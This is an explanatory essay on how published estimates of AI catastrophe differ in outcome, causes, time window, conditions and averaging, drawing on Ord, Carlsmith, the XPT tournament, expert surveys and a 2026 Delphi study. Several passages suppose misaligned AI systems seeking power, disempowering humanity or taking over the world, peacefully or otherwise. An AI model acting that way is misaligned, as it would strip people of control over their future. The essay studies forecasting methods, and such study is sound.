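# Comparing published estimates of AI catastrophe: outcomes, causes and time windows

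## What a published AI catastrophe estimate specifies

An AI catastrophe estimate is a published probability that artificial intelligence will do humanity enormous and usually permanent harm, such as killing everyone or leaving people alive but permanently without control of their future. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom collected some early estimates in an informal survey in 2008. Philosophers, AI researchers, company executives and forecasting groups now publish them. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, relied on subjective probabilities when it weighed that work against global health, biosecurity and farm animal welfare, according to *Not Even Wrong*, a Cosmos Institute essay critical of the practice.

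Three of these figures often appear side by side. Toby Ord, a philosopher, gave 10% in *The Precipice* (2020). *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gave about 5%. Superforecasters, people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, gave 0.38% in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. All three figures are in one row of a table by Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results with the institute. The row makes them look like estimates of the same event, with the highest 26 times the lowest.

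Each figure is the probability of a different event. Ord estimated the chance that "unaligned artificial intelligence" destroys humanity's long-term potential within about 100 years, whether through extinction or an unrecoverable collapse or dystopia. Carlsmith estimated the chance that, by 2070, AI systems seeking power in unintended ways permanently disempower nearly all of humanity, and that this amounts to a catastrophe in roughly Ord's sense. The superforecasters estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100. If AI systems took permanent control of the world in 2085 and destroyed humanity's long-term potential but left most people alive, the event would fall under Ord's estimate. It would fall outside Carlsmith's because it happened after 2070, and outside the superforecasters' because too many people survived.

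### The six fields

Six pieces of information fix what an estimate means:

- The endpoint is the outcome that must occur for the estimate to come true, such as extinction or the death of a tenth of humanity.
- The cause scope is the set of causes that count. Some authors count only misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Others add deliberate misuse, war or social breakdown.
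- The window is the period in which the outcome must occur.
- The conditions are whatever the author takes as given, for instance that someone has already built a very capable AI system.
- The respondents and the method are the people who gave the answer and the way in which they came to give it.
- The average is the rule that turns many people's answers into one number.

Even careful estimates often leave the outcome, causes or time window unspecified. For example, Toby Ord's book estimates a 10% risk from "unaligned" AI, but Michael Aird, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, could not tell from the book which dangers that word covers. Ord mostly discusses an AI system seizing control of the future, but he also mentions a gradual slide into a world run by AI and people deliberately misusing powerful systems. If the 10% excludes these other dangers, and they are not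 negligible, Ord's total for AI is higher than 10%.

The field for conditions needs a little probability theory. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. The notation is P(A | C), "the probability of A given C", and the definition is

P(A | C) = P(A and C) / P(C).

An estimate of AI catastrophe can be conditional on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most human cognitive work, or unconditional. Someone who sees a 50% chance that AGI arrives this century, with a 10% chance of catastrophe if it does and none if it does not, could honestly publish either 10%, the conditional figure, or 5%, the unconditional one. The XPT's organisers collected both kinds. In a survey after the tournament, they asked participants to assume that AGI had arisen by 2070, and the superforecasters' median for extinction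 by 2100 was 1%. Their median in the tournament, without that assumption, had been 0.225%. The assumption may not explain the whole increase, because the later question, as Hadshar quotes it, did not name a cause or define extinction.

An estimate can also be conditional on what people do. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of human extinction within three years at 70% if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. His overall probability would also depend on how likely such measures are and how much they would reduce the risk. If there is a 50% chance of regulation or a slowdown, and neither would increase the risk, the overall probability would be between 35% (if the measures eliminate the risk) and 70% (if they have no effect).

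A lone author's figure, like a respondent's, can be quite unstable. Ord wrote that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which for AI means roughly 3% to 30%, and Aird thought even that range surprisingly precise. Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities together, and the result ranged from about 1% with low values to about 40% with high ones. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%.

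A group's estimate depends heavily on who is in the group. The largest survey, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), reached 2,778 researchers, and Grace and colleagues (2024) reported its results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One question was how likely future progress in AI is to lead to human extinction, or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a mean of 16.2%. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard University put an adapted version to their audience beforehand, the mean was 50.5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Much of the gap is probably because the audience had chosen to come, but the organisers had also added a parenthesis to the wording and offered ranges to tick, and AI had progressed for more than two years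 between the surveys. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the same question to 241 language models instead of people, and warns that their answers probably echo their training data, including published expert polls.

Whether an estimate is a mean or a median matters because opinions on this subject are lopsided. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. The researchers whose mean was 16.2% had a median of 5%, so at least half of them answered 5% or less. A minority with very high answers pulls the mean up. For example, if one respondent in ten says 90%, those answers add nine percentage points to the mean but may not change the median. A third kind of figure, the share of respondents who gave at least a certain probability, is easy to misread as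 a probability of catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, given AI that can outperform humans on all tasks.

The table gives the fields for eight estimates. "Not stated" means that the question or remark behind the number doesn't specify that field, though the speaker may have been clearer elsewhere.

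| Estimate | Endpoint | Causes counted | Window | Conditions | Respondents and method | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 10% | Destruction of humanity's long-term potential | "Unaligned" AI, *not defined* | About 100 years from 2020 | None | One author, in a book | Single figure |
| Carlsmith, 5% (over 10% from May 2022) | Permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans, amounting to existential catastrophe | Misaligned AI that seeks power | By 2070 | None | One author, multiplying six probabilities | Single figure |
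| XPT superforecasters, 0.38% | Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | AI | By 2100 | None | 88 forecasters, in a four-stage tournament | Median |
| XPT superforecasters, later survey, 1% | Extinction, *not defined* | *Not stated* | By 2100 | AGI by 2070 | 78 forecasters, in a survey after the tournament | Median |
| Grace and colleagues, 5% or 16.2% | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Future AI advances | *Not stated* | None | 1,321 AI researchers, in a survey | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
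| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, 10–25% | Something going "catastrophically wrong" on the scale of civilisation | *Not stated* | *Not stated* | *Not stated* | One person, in public remarks | Range |
| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, over 10% | Extinction | AI, *kind not stated* | Ten years from 2026 | *Not stated* | One person, in a public statement | Lower limit |
| Marcus Williams, 70% | Extinction | AI, *kind not stated* | Three years from 2026 | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | One person, as the press reported | Single figure |

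### P(doom)

Amodei's figure leaves nearly every field empty, which is typical of what people now call a P(doom), short for "probability of doom". The term began in the late 2000s as an inside joke among rationalists, an online community devoted to careful reasoning. It became widely known in 2023, when AI researchers signed an open letter about the technology's dangers.

The term "AI catastrophe" has no fixed outcome, range of causes or time window. In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, spoke of a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic", a phrase that doesn't specify which outcomes count. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the probability of human extinction at about 50%, but he gave no date in the interview that *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* cites. Collections of such estimates list Eliezer Yudkowsky's 95–100% alongside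 Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% and Marc Andreessen's 0%.

A Cosmos Institute essay argues that this spread discredits the estimates, since we would doubt cardiologists who had the same scans and patient history but put the chance of heart failure at anything from 0.1% to 99%. The comparison is a little unfair, because the cardiologists are all answering one question about one patient, while some of the spread in P(doom) comes from people answering different questions. We can't tell how much until each estimate's outcome, cause and time window are specified, but different definitions alone are unlikely to explain a range from 0% to 95%.

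The essay's deeper objection is that P(doom) can't be checked the way an insurer checks a mortality rate against deaths. Human extinction has no comparable past cases to count, so every P(doom) is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly someone believes something. On this view, the only constraint on such a number is coherence, meaning that a person's probabilities must fit together. That description is fair, and it limits what anyone can learn from a single estimate. But coherence has consequences that anyone can check, and one of them is enough to distinguish many apparent disagreements from real ones.

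### Nested and overlapping outcomes

If outcome A is a special case of outcome B, the two are nested, and P(A) is at most P(B). Extinction is one form of existential catastrophe on Ord's definition, so a coherent forecaster cannot give extinction the higher probability when the causes, window and conditions are the same. Time windows are nested in the same way. The XPT superforecasters gave AI extinction a probability of 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. The 2050 figure could not coherently have been the larger, because every extinction by 2050 is also an extinction by 2100.

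When two outcomes overlap but neither includes the other, the probability of one sets no upper or lower limit on the probability of the other. The death of a tenth of humanity and the permanent loss of human control are an example. Someone could use AI to design a plague that kills a billion people, and humanity could still recover and go on governing itself. AI systems could also take control permanently without killing anyone.

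The rule applies to the estimates of one person, or to the medians and means of a group whose members all answered both questions, since these keep the ordering of the individual answers. When estimates from different people break the rule, it suggests that those people disagree. In the XPT, the AI experts gave a 3% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, while the superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by then. The experts thus gave the narrower event a higher probability than the superforecasters gave the wider one, and adjusting the endpoints would not remove that disagreement.

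One estimate nests inside another only if its endpoint, cause scope and window are all at least as narrow, under the same conditions. Carlsmith's estimate nests inside Ord's because it uses Ord's notion of existential catastrophe, counts only power-seeking AI, which is the case Ord mainly discusses, and has a window that ends fifty years sooner. One person could therefore hold both Carlsmith's 5% and Ord's 10%, so the two numbers are not evidence that Carlsmith and Ord disagreed. Carlsmith's revised figure of more than 10% is inconsistent with Ord's 10%, because a narrower event cannot be more likely than a wider one that includes it. This suggests that Carlsmith in 2022 was more worried than Ord had been in 2020, though the difference may be smaller than the rounding in Ord's number.

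The superforecasters' 0.38% is harder to compare with the other estimates. Hadshar calls Ord's definition of the outcome "strictly broader" than the tournament's, and Ord's window is longer. However, the two estimates may cover different causes. If a terrorist used an obedient AI system to design a pathogen that killed everyone, the forecasters might well count it as extinction caused by AI, but it would fall under Ord's 10% only if "unaligned" extends to misuse, which Aird could not settle. Carlsmith's 5% is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the superforecasters' figure, because either event can occur without the other. Carlsmith's can occur with billions of survivors, and the superforecasters' can occur through misuse or in 2090, after his window ends.

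## Which outcomes the estimates count

Some outcomes are defined by a number of deaths or survivors, which could in principle be counted. Others are defined by a permanent loss, such as the loss of control or potential, and deciding whether the loss has happened takes judgement. Forecasting projects mostly use numbers, while philosophers and surveys of AI researchers mostly use permanent losses.

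### Endpoints set by a death toll

The XPT's definition of extinction includes a fall in population below 5,000, even if the survivors' descendants later repopulate the Earth. Even so, the threshold is very hard to reach. One team of forecasters quoted by Hadshar pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that about ten thousand people live without contact with the outside world. Several teams thought that a hostile AI system would have little reason to hunt such people down. Someone who agrees can put the probability of extinction well below 1% and still think it quite likely that AI destroys civilisation.

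The tournament's other outcome, catastrophe, meant that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humans within five years. Ten percent of a world population of 8 billion is 800 million people. Perhaps no event in recorded history has killed that large a share of humanity that quickly. The Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20%, according to *The Extinction Tournament*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post on the results, but they took decades.

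In their 2008 survey, Sandberg and Bostrom asked about "superintelligent" AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, killing one billion people by 2100, and asked separately about extinction. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has one question on whether an AI failure will cut the population by more than 10% and another on a cut of more than 95%. A 95% cut from 8 billion could leave almost 400 million people alive, 80,000 times the XPT's cut-off for extinction. Hadshar lists the Metaculus figure for the 95% cut alongside the XPT's extinction figures and notes the difference in a footnote. Alongside the catastrophe figures, she lists Carlsmith's estimate of about 14% for AI systems seeking power and doing more than roughly $1 trillion of damage, which could happen without any deaths.

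### Endpoints set by a permanent loss

Ord's endpoint, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, follows a tradition that Bostrom began. *Extinction of the human species* restates Bostrom's 2013 definition of existential risk as covering the premature extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life" and the permanent, drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. Like Ord's endpoint, this definition includes unrecoverable collapses and some dystopias.

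In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves rejects the simpler idea that existential catastrophe is human extinction. One of her objections is that humanity will inevitably die out at some point, and few people would call that a catastrophe if it came after billions of flourishing years. This is why Bostrom's definition includes the word "premature". Usage is looser in practice. The review that restates Bostrom's definition uses "existential risk" and "extinction risk" interchangeably for its own purposes, and describes "global catastrophic risk" as having no single definition.

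The AI Impacts wording, extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", doesn't make clear which permanent losses of control count. On one reading, they all do, because any permanent loss of control is as severe as extinction. On another, a loss of control counts only if it is about as bad as everyone dying, which would exclude a comfortable life under AI rule.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics debated the risk for eight weeks. The project defined existential catastrophe as either extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". To make permanent loss measurable, it counted a collapse as unrecoverable if, for at least a million years, annual world output stayed below $1 trillion in 2022 dollars (about 1% of world output that year) or the population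 stayed below one million. These thresholds describe a ruined civilisation well, but a rich civilisation that people no longer control would not meet them.

The institute also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years: large falls in population, very low self-reported well-being, or extinction. The worried group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%, compared with 20% and 0.12% for existential catastrophe by 2100. The longer window accounts for some of this convergence, so the figures don't isolate the effect of counting more outcomes.

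AI takeover has no standard definition, but the term usually means that AI systems that do not share human values come to govern the world. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote a definition for the same project and later conceded that it might not match people's intuitions about which AI futures are good or bad. Part of the difficulty is that AI could come to govern the world without causing a disaster. When the institute asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the worried group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The question did not ask whether displacement would be bad, so these dates are not forecasts of catastrophe.

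### The MIT Delphi study

The word "catastrophic" can also mean something far smaller. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's answers and reasons in between. A group based at MIT FutureTech ran the study from September to November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries. It covered 24 categories of AI risk, from discrimination to dangerous capabilities, and the experts rated only the categories they knew. For each category, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments continue as they are, and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks.

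Ten kinds of harm could count as catastrophic, including more than a million deaths, a financial loss of $100 billion, and civilisation-scale damage such as a global loss of privacy or "authoritarian lock-in". The experts gave 18 of the 24 risk categories at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 if nothing changes. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. With pragmatic efforts to reduce the risks, every category still had at least a 5% chance, and the figure for AI pursuing goals in conflict with human ones fell from about 17% to 9%.

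The study's bar for deaths is hundreds of times lower than the lowest death toll among the other endpoints:

| Endpoint | Deaths needed, if the population is 8 billion | Multiple of the Delphi study's bar |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi study, catastrophic harm | 1 million | 1 |
| XPT catastrophe | 800 million | 800 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom's lesser endpoint | 1 billion | 1,000 |
| Metaculus, 95% fall | 7.6 billion | 7,600 |
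| XPT extinction | All but 5,000 people | About 8,000 |

An outcome can also qualify without killing anyone if it causes a loss of $100 billion, which is about a thousandth of the world's annual economic output and a tenth of the damage in Carlsmith's intermediate step. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because estimates of existing damage were already above that.

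Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the ten kinds of harm may not be equally bad at each level. They suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. An expert who answered 20% may have been thinking of a financial crash, a pandemic or a surveillance state, and readers can't tell which from the published figure. They therefore can't convert the study's percentages into the probability of a given death toll without more information.

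In the XPT, superforecasters put the chance of AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01%, and AI experts put it at 0.35%. Saeri and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results to their more lenient definition, which surely explains a large part of it. But their Delphi figures are also means rather than medians, and they come from specialists, some of them volunteers, rating their own fields. The 24 percentages can't be added up because one disaster could fall into several categories, and the researchers did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe.

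### Which endpoints nest

The relations in the table below assume that AI caused the outcome in every case and that the windows are the same.

| First outcome | Second outcome | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| 95% fall in population | 10% fall in population | First nests inside second |
| XPT extinction | 95% fall in population | First nests inside second |
| XPT extinction | XPT catastrophe | First nests inside second for any window shorter than about 680 years |
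| One billion deaths within five years | XPT catastrophe | First nests inside second while the population is below 10 billion |
| XPT catastrophe | Delphi study's catastrophic harm | First nests inside second |
| Unrecoverable collapse | Loss of long-term potential | First nests inside second |
| XPT extinction | Loss of long-term potential | First nests inside second, with two unusual exceptions |
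| XPT catastrophe | Loss of long-term potential | Overlap only |
| AI takeover | XPT catastrophe | Overlap only |
| AI takeover | Loss of long-term potential | Overlap only |

The XPT's five-year limit might seem to stop extinction from nesting inside catastrophe, because a population could dwindle slowly. Arithmetic rules this out. If the population never fell by more than 10% in any five years, then after *n* five-year periods at least

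8 billion × 0.9ⁿ

people would remain. There are fewer than 16 such periods between 2022 and 2100, and 0.9¹⁶ is about 0.185, so about 1.5 billion people would still be alive. A fall below 5,000 at this rate would take 136 periods, or 680 years. Any extinction by 2100 must therefore include a five-year stretch in which more than a tenth of humanity dies.

At today's population of 8 billion, one billion deaths is 12.5% of humanity, a higher threshold than the XPT's 10%. If the population passed 10 billion, the XPT's threshold would be the higher one.

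XPT extinction might not be an existential catastrophe in two cases. In the first, the population falls below the cut-off of 5,000 people, but civilisation eventually recovers. In the second, every human dies, but AI systems survive and build a future as good as the one humanity would have had. Bostrom's phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" could cover such successors, in which case human extinction would not destroy the potential he had in mind. Both cases seem unlikely enough to leave out of most estimates.

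### Four hard cases

Suppose that one of the following happens within the window, and that AI caused it. The table gives whether each endpoint has occurred.

| Endpoint | AI rules and humans live comfortably | Half of humanity dies and civilisation recovers | 10,000 people survive and never rebuild | A permanent human dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT extinction | No | No | No | No |
| XPT catastrophe | No | Yes, if within five years | Yes, if within five years | No |
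| One billion deaths | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Metaculus, 95% fall | No | No | Yes | No |
| Loss of long-term potential | Disputed | No | Yes | Probably |
| AI Impacts wording | Unclear | No | Probably | Unclear |
| Unrecoverable collapse | No | No | Yes | No |
| AI takeover | Yes, if the AI does not share human values | No | Only if AI systems rule | No |
| Delphi study's catastrophic harm | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes |

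The case of the 10,000 survivors shows how much depends on the XPT's cut-off for extinction. If only the uncontacted peoples were left, with no prospect of rebuilding, nearly everything people usually mean by civilisation would be lost permanently. An XPT forecaster who was certain of this outcome, and that nothing worse would follow, should still have put AI extinction at 0%. The same forecaster should have put AI catastrophe at 100%, but so should someone certain of 900 million deaths and a full recovery. Neither question distinguishes the permanent collapse from the recovery, though Ord would consider the collapse far worse.

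A disaster that killed half of humanity, about four billion people, would not count as an existential catastrophe if civilisation recovered. Nobody could tell for decades or centuries whether the recovery was complete, so an author who expects such a disaster has to include in the estimate some probability that civilisation never fully recovers.

Endpoints defined by death toll do not count a permanent human dictatorship. It could count as an unrecoverable dystopia under Ord's definition, though how oppressive it would have to be is debatable. It doesn't count towards Carlsmith's estimate, which covers only disempowerment of humanity by AI systems. The AI Impacts wording is ambiguous here, since a dictator disempowers nearly everyone but is still a member of the species. Of 59 attendees surveyed before the Summit on Existential Security, a 2026 gathering of leaders in existential-risk and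 AI safety work, 43 wanted more resources for preventing AI-enabled takeovers by humans, such as a permanent authoritarian state.

### How respondents read the vague terms

An outcome in which people live comfortably under AI rule is the hardest to classify, because published wordings rarely make clear whether it counts and respondents interpret them differently. The survey before the summit asked for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%.

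The question did not define disempowerment, and several respondents supplied their own definitions. One would not count an outcome as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence, even if no humans of today's kind remained. Another excluded a deliberate handover to a successor species that kept many human values. A third put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that this might not make the future bad. A fourth wondered how much control most people have over their time even now.

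At least some of the spread in the answers must come from these different readings, but the published results don't show how much. The survey is also weak evidence of how worried experts are in general, because the organisers chose whom to invite and published answers only from attendees who agreed to publication.

In a small poll on an effective altruism forum, 21 respondents chose, from a list of 11 outcomes, the mildest one they would still call doom. The outcomes ranged from mass suffering and extinction to a world where everyone became better off but inequality grew. In between, AI kept about a thousand people alive in a space station, or took control without bloodshed and barred humans from settling space while human welfare rose rapidly. About 80% of respondents did not count disempowerment as doom.

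Follow-up polls on the same page asked for probabilities, assuming that AGI is built. The median for a mass loss of life was 15%, from 12 people. The median for disempowerment without a mass loss of life was also 15%, from a handful of people. Someone who gave both answers would have a P(doom) of 15% if disempowerment doesn't count and 30% if it does. The 80% is only a rough indication because the respondents were few and self-selected, but the doubling doesn't depend on the sample.

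### Whether mild disempowerment belongs in existential risk

Suppose AI systems take control peacefully, leave humanity the Solar System and keep the rest of the reachable universe, about four billion galaxies. People live long, prosperous lives but can never expand further. Is this an existential catastrophe?

Some people count a future in which humanity survives but never gets to use other galaxies as an existential catastrophe. They argue that it fits Bostrom's definition because humanity would have permanently lost nearly all of what it could have had. Humanity is the only intelligent life known to be in a position to use those galaxies, they say, so giving them up is a real loss even if nobody alive misses them. They also worry that people who read "doom" in its everyday sense will overlook this loss. An author could honestly give a 20% chance of doom and a 90% chance of existential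 catastrophe, and most of the audience would notice only the 20%.

Critics of the wide definition measure losses from the present. To them, missing out on galaxies that humanity has never had is in a different category from the death of everyone alive. They also appeal to ordinary English, in which a war is existential for a country if it might destroy the country, but not if it might only limit its growth. A further objection is that the wide definition includes some wonderful futures, because humanity might realise only 1% of its potential and still have a future better than almost anyone now imagines. One suggested fix is to count only losses of more than 99.999% of the potential. Another is to set a minimum value that the future must reach, whatever share of the potential that is.

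What the AI systems would do with the galaxies also matters. If they cared enough to leave humanity a home, their values might be human-like enough for them to do something worthwhile with the rest, and they could be the intelligent life whose potential matters in Bostrom's wording. Peaceful disempowerment might then not be a catastrophe, even on the wide definition.

Including the peaceful case hardly changes an estimate if that case is very unlikely, but can raise it from 20% to 90% if it is the most likely result of building advanced AI. Some people think a peaceful outcome would take extraordinary luck, because AI systems able to take over the universe would have little reason to leave humanity even a small part of it. Others think that training on human writing will leave AI systems with some sympathy for people, and that sparing them would take almost none of the systems' resources.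 Authors can avoid the problem by publishing separate probabilities for extinction, for disempowerment that leaves people badly off and for disempowerment that leaves them comfortable. These outcomes exclude one another, so readers can add up the probabilities of those they consider catastrophic.

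## How one forecaster's extinction and lesser-catastrophe estimates compare

Few authors publish separate probabilities for separate outcomes. When someone does, readers can divide one figure by the other and use the result to convert estimates from people who gave only one. Suppose that extinction, E, nests inside a wider catastrophe, C, with the same causes and window. Then

P(E) = P(C) × P(E | C).

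P(E | C) is the chance that a catastrophe, if it happens, ends in extinction within the window. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 2% chance of extinction puts P(E | C) at 20%. The catastrophe-to-extinction ratio is the inverse, 5. If another forecaster has published only a 30% chance of catastrophe, dividing it by the first forecaster's ratio gives a 6% chance of extinction.

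The conversion assumes that both people would give the same P(E | C), even if they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Dividing the extinction estimate by the catastrophe estimate also cancels some errors. A forecaster who expects advanced AI far too soon will probably overestimate both probabilities, but if both are too high by a similar factor, their ratio will be about right.

### The XPT's forecasts

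The XPT suits this method because the same forecasters estimated AI catastrophe and AI extinction for the same dates. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters. Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but her table shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, so she may have swapped the two totals. Over four stages, the forecasters worked in teams and revised their forecasts and written explanations, and the organisers gave prizes for well-reasoned explanations.

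Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 for many decades, so for dates after 2030 the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for accurately predicting the answers of other experts and superforecasters. People who are good at this also tend to be accurate on short-range questions, but it is unknown whether this holds for long-range ones. Within both groups, forecasters with higher scores gave lower estimates of AI risk. Superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. This may be because they are a fairly small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

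The table gives the median forecasts for AI. The ratios are the catastrophe figure divided by the extinction figure.

| Forecasters | Figure | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (88) | Catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | Extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | Ratio | 100 | 24 | 5.6 |
| AI experts (30 for catastrophe, 29 for extinction) | Catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
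| | Extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Ratio | 18 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Superforecasters in the top fifth by reciprocal score (16) | Catastrophe | 0.001% | 0.46% | 1.82% |
| | Extinction | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.088% |
| | Ratio | 10 | 230 | 21 |
| AI experts in the top fifth (5) | Catastrophe | 0.03% | 0.5% | 3% |
| | Extinction | 0.0003% | 0.08% | 0.24% |
| | Ratio | 100 | 6 | 13 |

For 2100, the superforecasters' ratio of 5.6 implies an 18% chance that an AI catastrophe ends in extinction, and the experts' ratio of 4 implies a 25% chance. The two groups differed much more on the chance of a catastrophe, which the experts put almost six times as high as the superforecasters did.

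Some of the answers behind these medians were careless. One participant later recalled people giving an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is incoherent. Another said that only about a third of their group joined the discussion. A median can stay about the same despite a few bad answers, but the top fifth of experts is only five people, so one changed answer could change the ratio a lot.

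### Why the ratio shrinks as the window lengthens

In both full groups, the ratio falls as the deadline moves from 2030 to 2100, partly because extinction takes longer than catastrophe. A short window therefore misses some extinctions that are already under way. For example, if AI-designed plagues killed a tenth of humanity in 2029 and the last survivors died in 2045, the disaster would count as a catastrophe by 2030 but as an extinction only by 2050.

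Forecasters probably also expect later AI systems to be more capable of killing everyone. Between 2050 and 2100, the superforecasters' catastrophe figure rises by 1.4 percentage points and their extinction figure by 0.35, a ratio of 4. Between 2030 and 2050, the ratio is 24. Roughly, then, they thought a catastrophe in the second half of the century was six times as likely to cause extinction as one in the two decades before it. This comparison is rough because some extinctions after 2050 would follow from earlier catastrophes, and because the increases are differences between medians.

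The 2030 ratio is especially fragile because the probabilities are so small. The superforecasters' 0.0001% is one in a million, and few people can distinguish that from one in 100,000 by judgement. If the median had been one in 100,000, the ratio would have been 10 instead of 100. The top fifth of superforecasters don't follow the pattern. Their ratios are 10, 230 and 21, which looks more like noise from 16 people than a considered view about 2050.

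### A ratio of medians is not the median ratio

The XPT ratios come from dividing one group median by another. That can produce a number that nobody in the group believes. Take three invented forecasters:

| Forecaster | Catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 0.5% | 2 |
| Second | 2% | 0.02% | 100 |
| Third | 10% | 0.1% | 100 |
| Median | 2% | 0.1% | 100 |

The median of the forecasters' individual ratios of catastrophe to extinction probability is 100, but the median catastrophe estimate (2%) divided by the median extinction estimate (0.1%) is only 20. The forecaster with the median catastrophe estimate is not the one with the median extinction estimate. The ratio of the means is easier to interpret because it is the inverse of the group's average P(E | C), weighted by each forecaster's probability of catastrophe.

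Computing each person's ratio first and then taking the median avoids this problem, but it requires the individual answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) used this method on a related question, AI's share of all catastrophic risk. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert estimates were 10% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 15% for a catastrophe from any cause, a ratio of two-thirds. The median of the individual shares was also about two-thirds. The two methods agreed in that case, but they might not agree on the XPT's data.

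### The spring 2026 catastrophe forecast

Those answers came from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe, using the XPT's threshold of more than a tenth of humanity dying within five years.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the experts' unconditional medians. The superforecasters' medians come from the Greek news site Insider.gr, which relayed a Bloomberg article. The panel also gave estimates under two assumptions about AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

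| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts, assuming slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, assuming rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models (September 2026) | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The superforecasters' figure for 2100 is close to the 2.13% from 2022, while the experts' 5% is less than half of the earlier 12%. The two projects used different panels of experts, so the drop doesn't mean anyone became less worried. The superforecasters' figure for 2030 rose tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1%, even though little more than half as much time remained.

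The AI models' figures come from a dashboard that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in September 2026. Four leading models forecast disasters, and the headline number is the median of their forecasts. For 2050, the individual models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The institute justifies using the models partly by noting that one matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July 2026. Like superforecasters' short-range records, that result is weak support for a forecast about 2100.

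The highlights of the 2026 survey give no extinction figure, but the XPT ratios allow a rough estimate. Dividing the experts' 5% by 4 gives about 1.3% by 2100, and dividing the superforecasters' 2.4% by 5.6 gives about 0.4%. Using the top fifth's ratio of 21 instead lowers the superforecasters' figure to about 0.1%. The choice of ratio therefore changes their figure almost fourfold, apart from any uncertainty in the 2026 numbers.

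The post on the dashboard also compares the experts' figures with a 25% chance of "human extinction" that it attributes to Dario Amodei. Amodei gave 25% as the chance that things go "really, really badly", which is a wider outcome. Working out his extinction estimate from that figure would require a ratio between the two outcomes, which he has not supplied.

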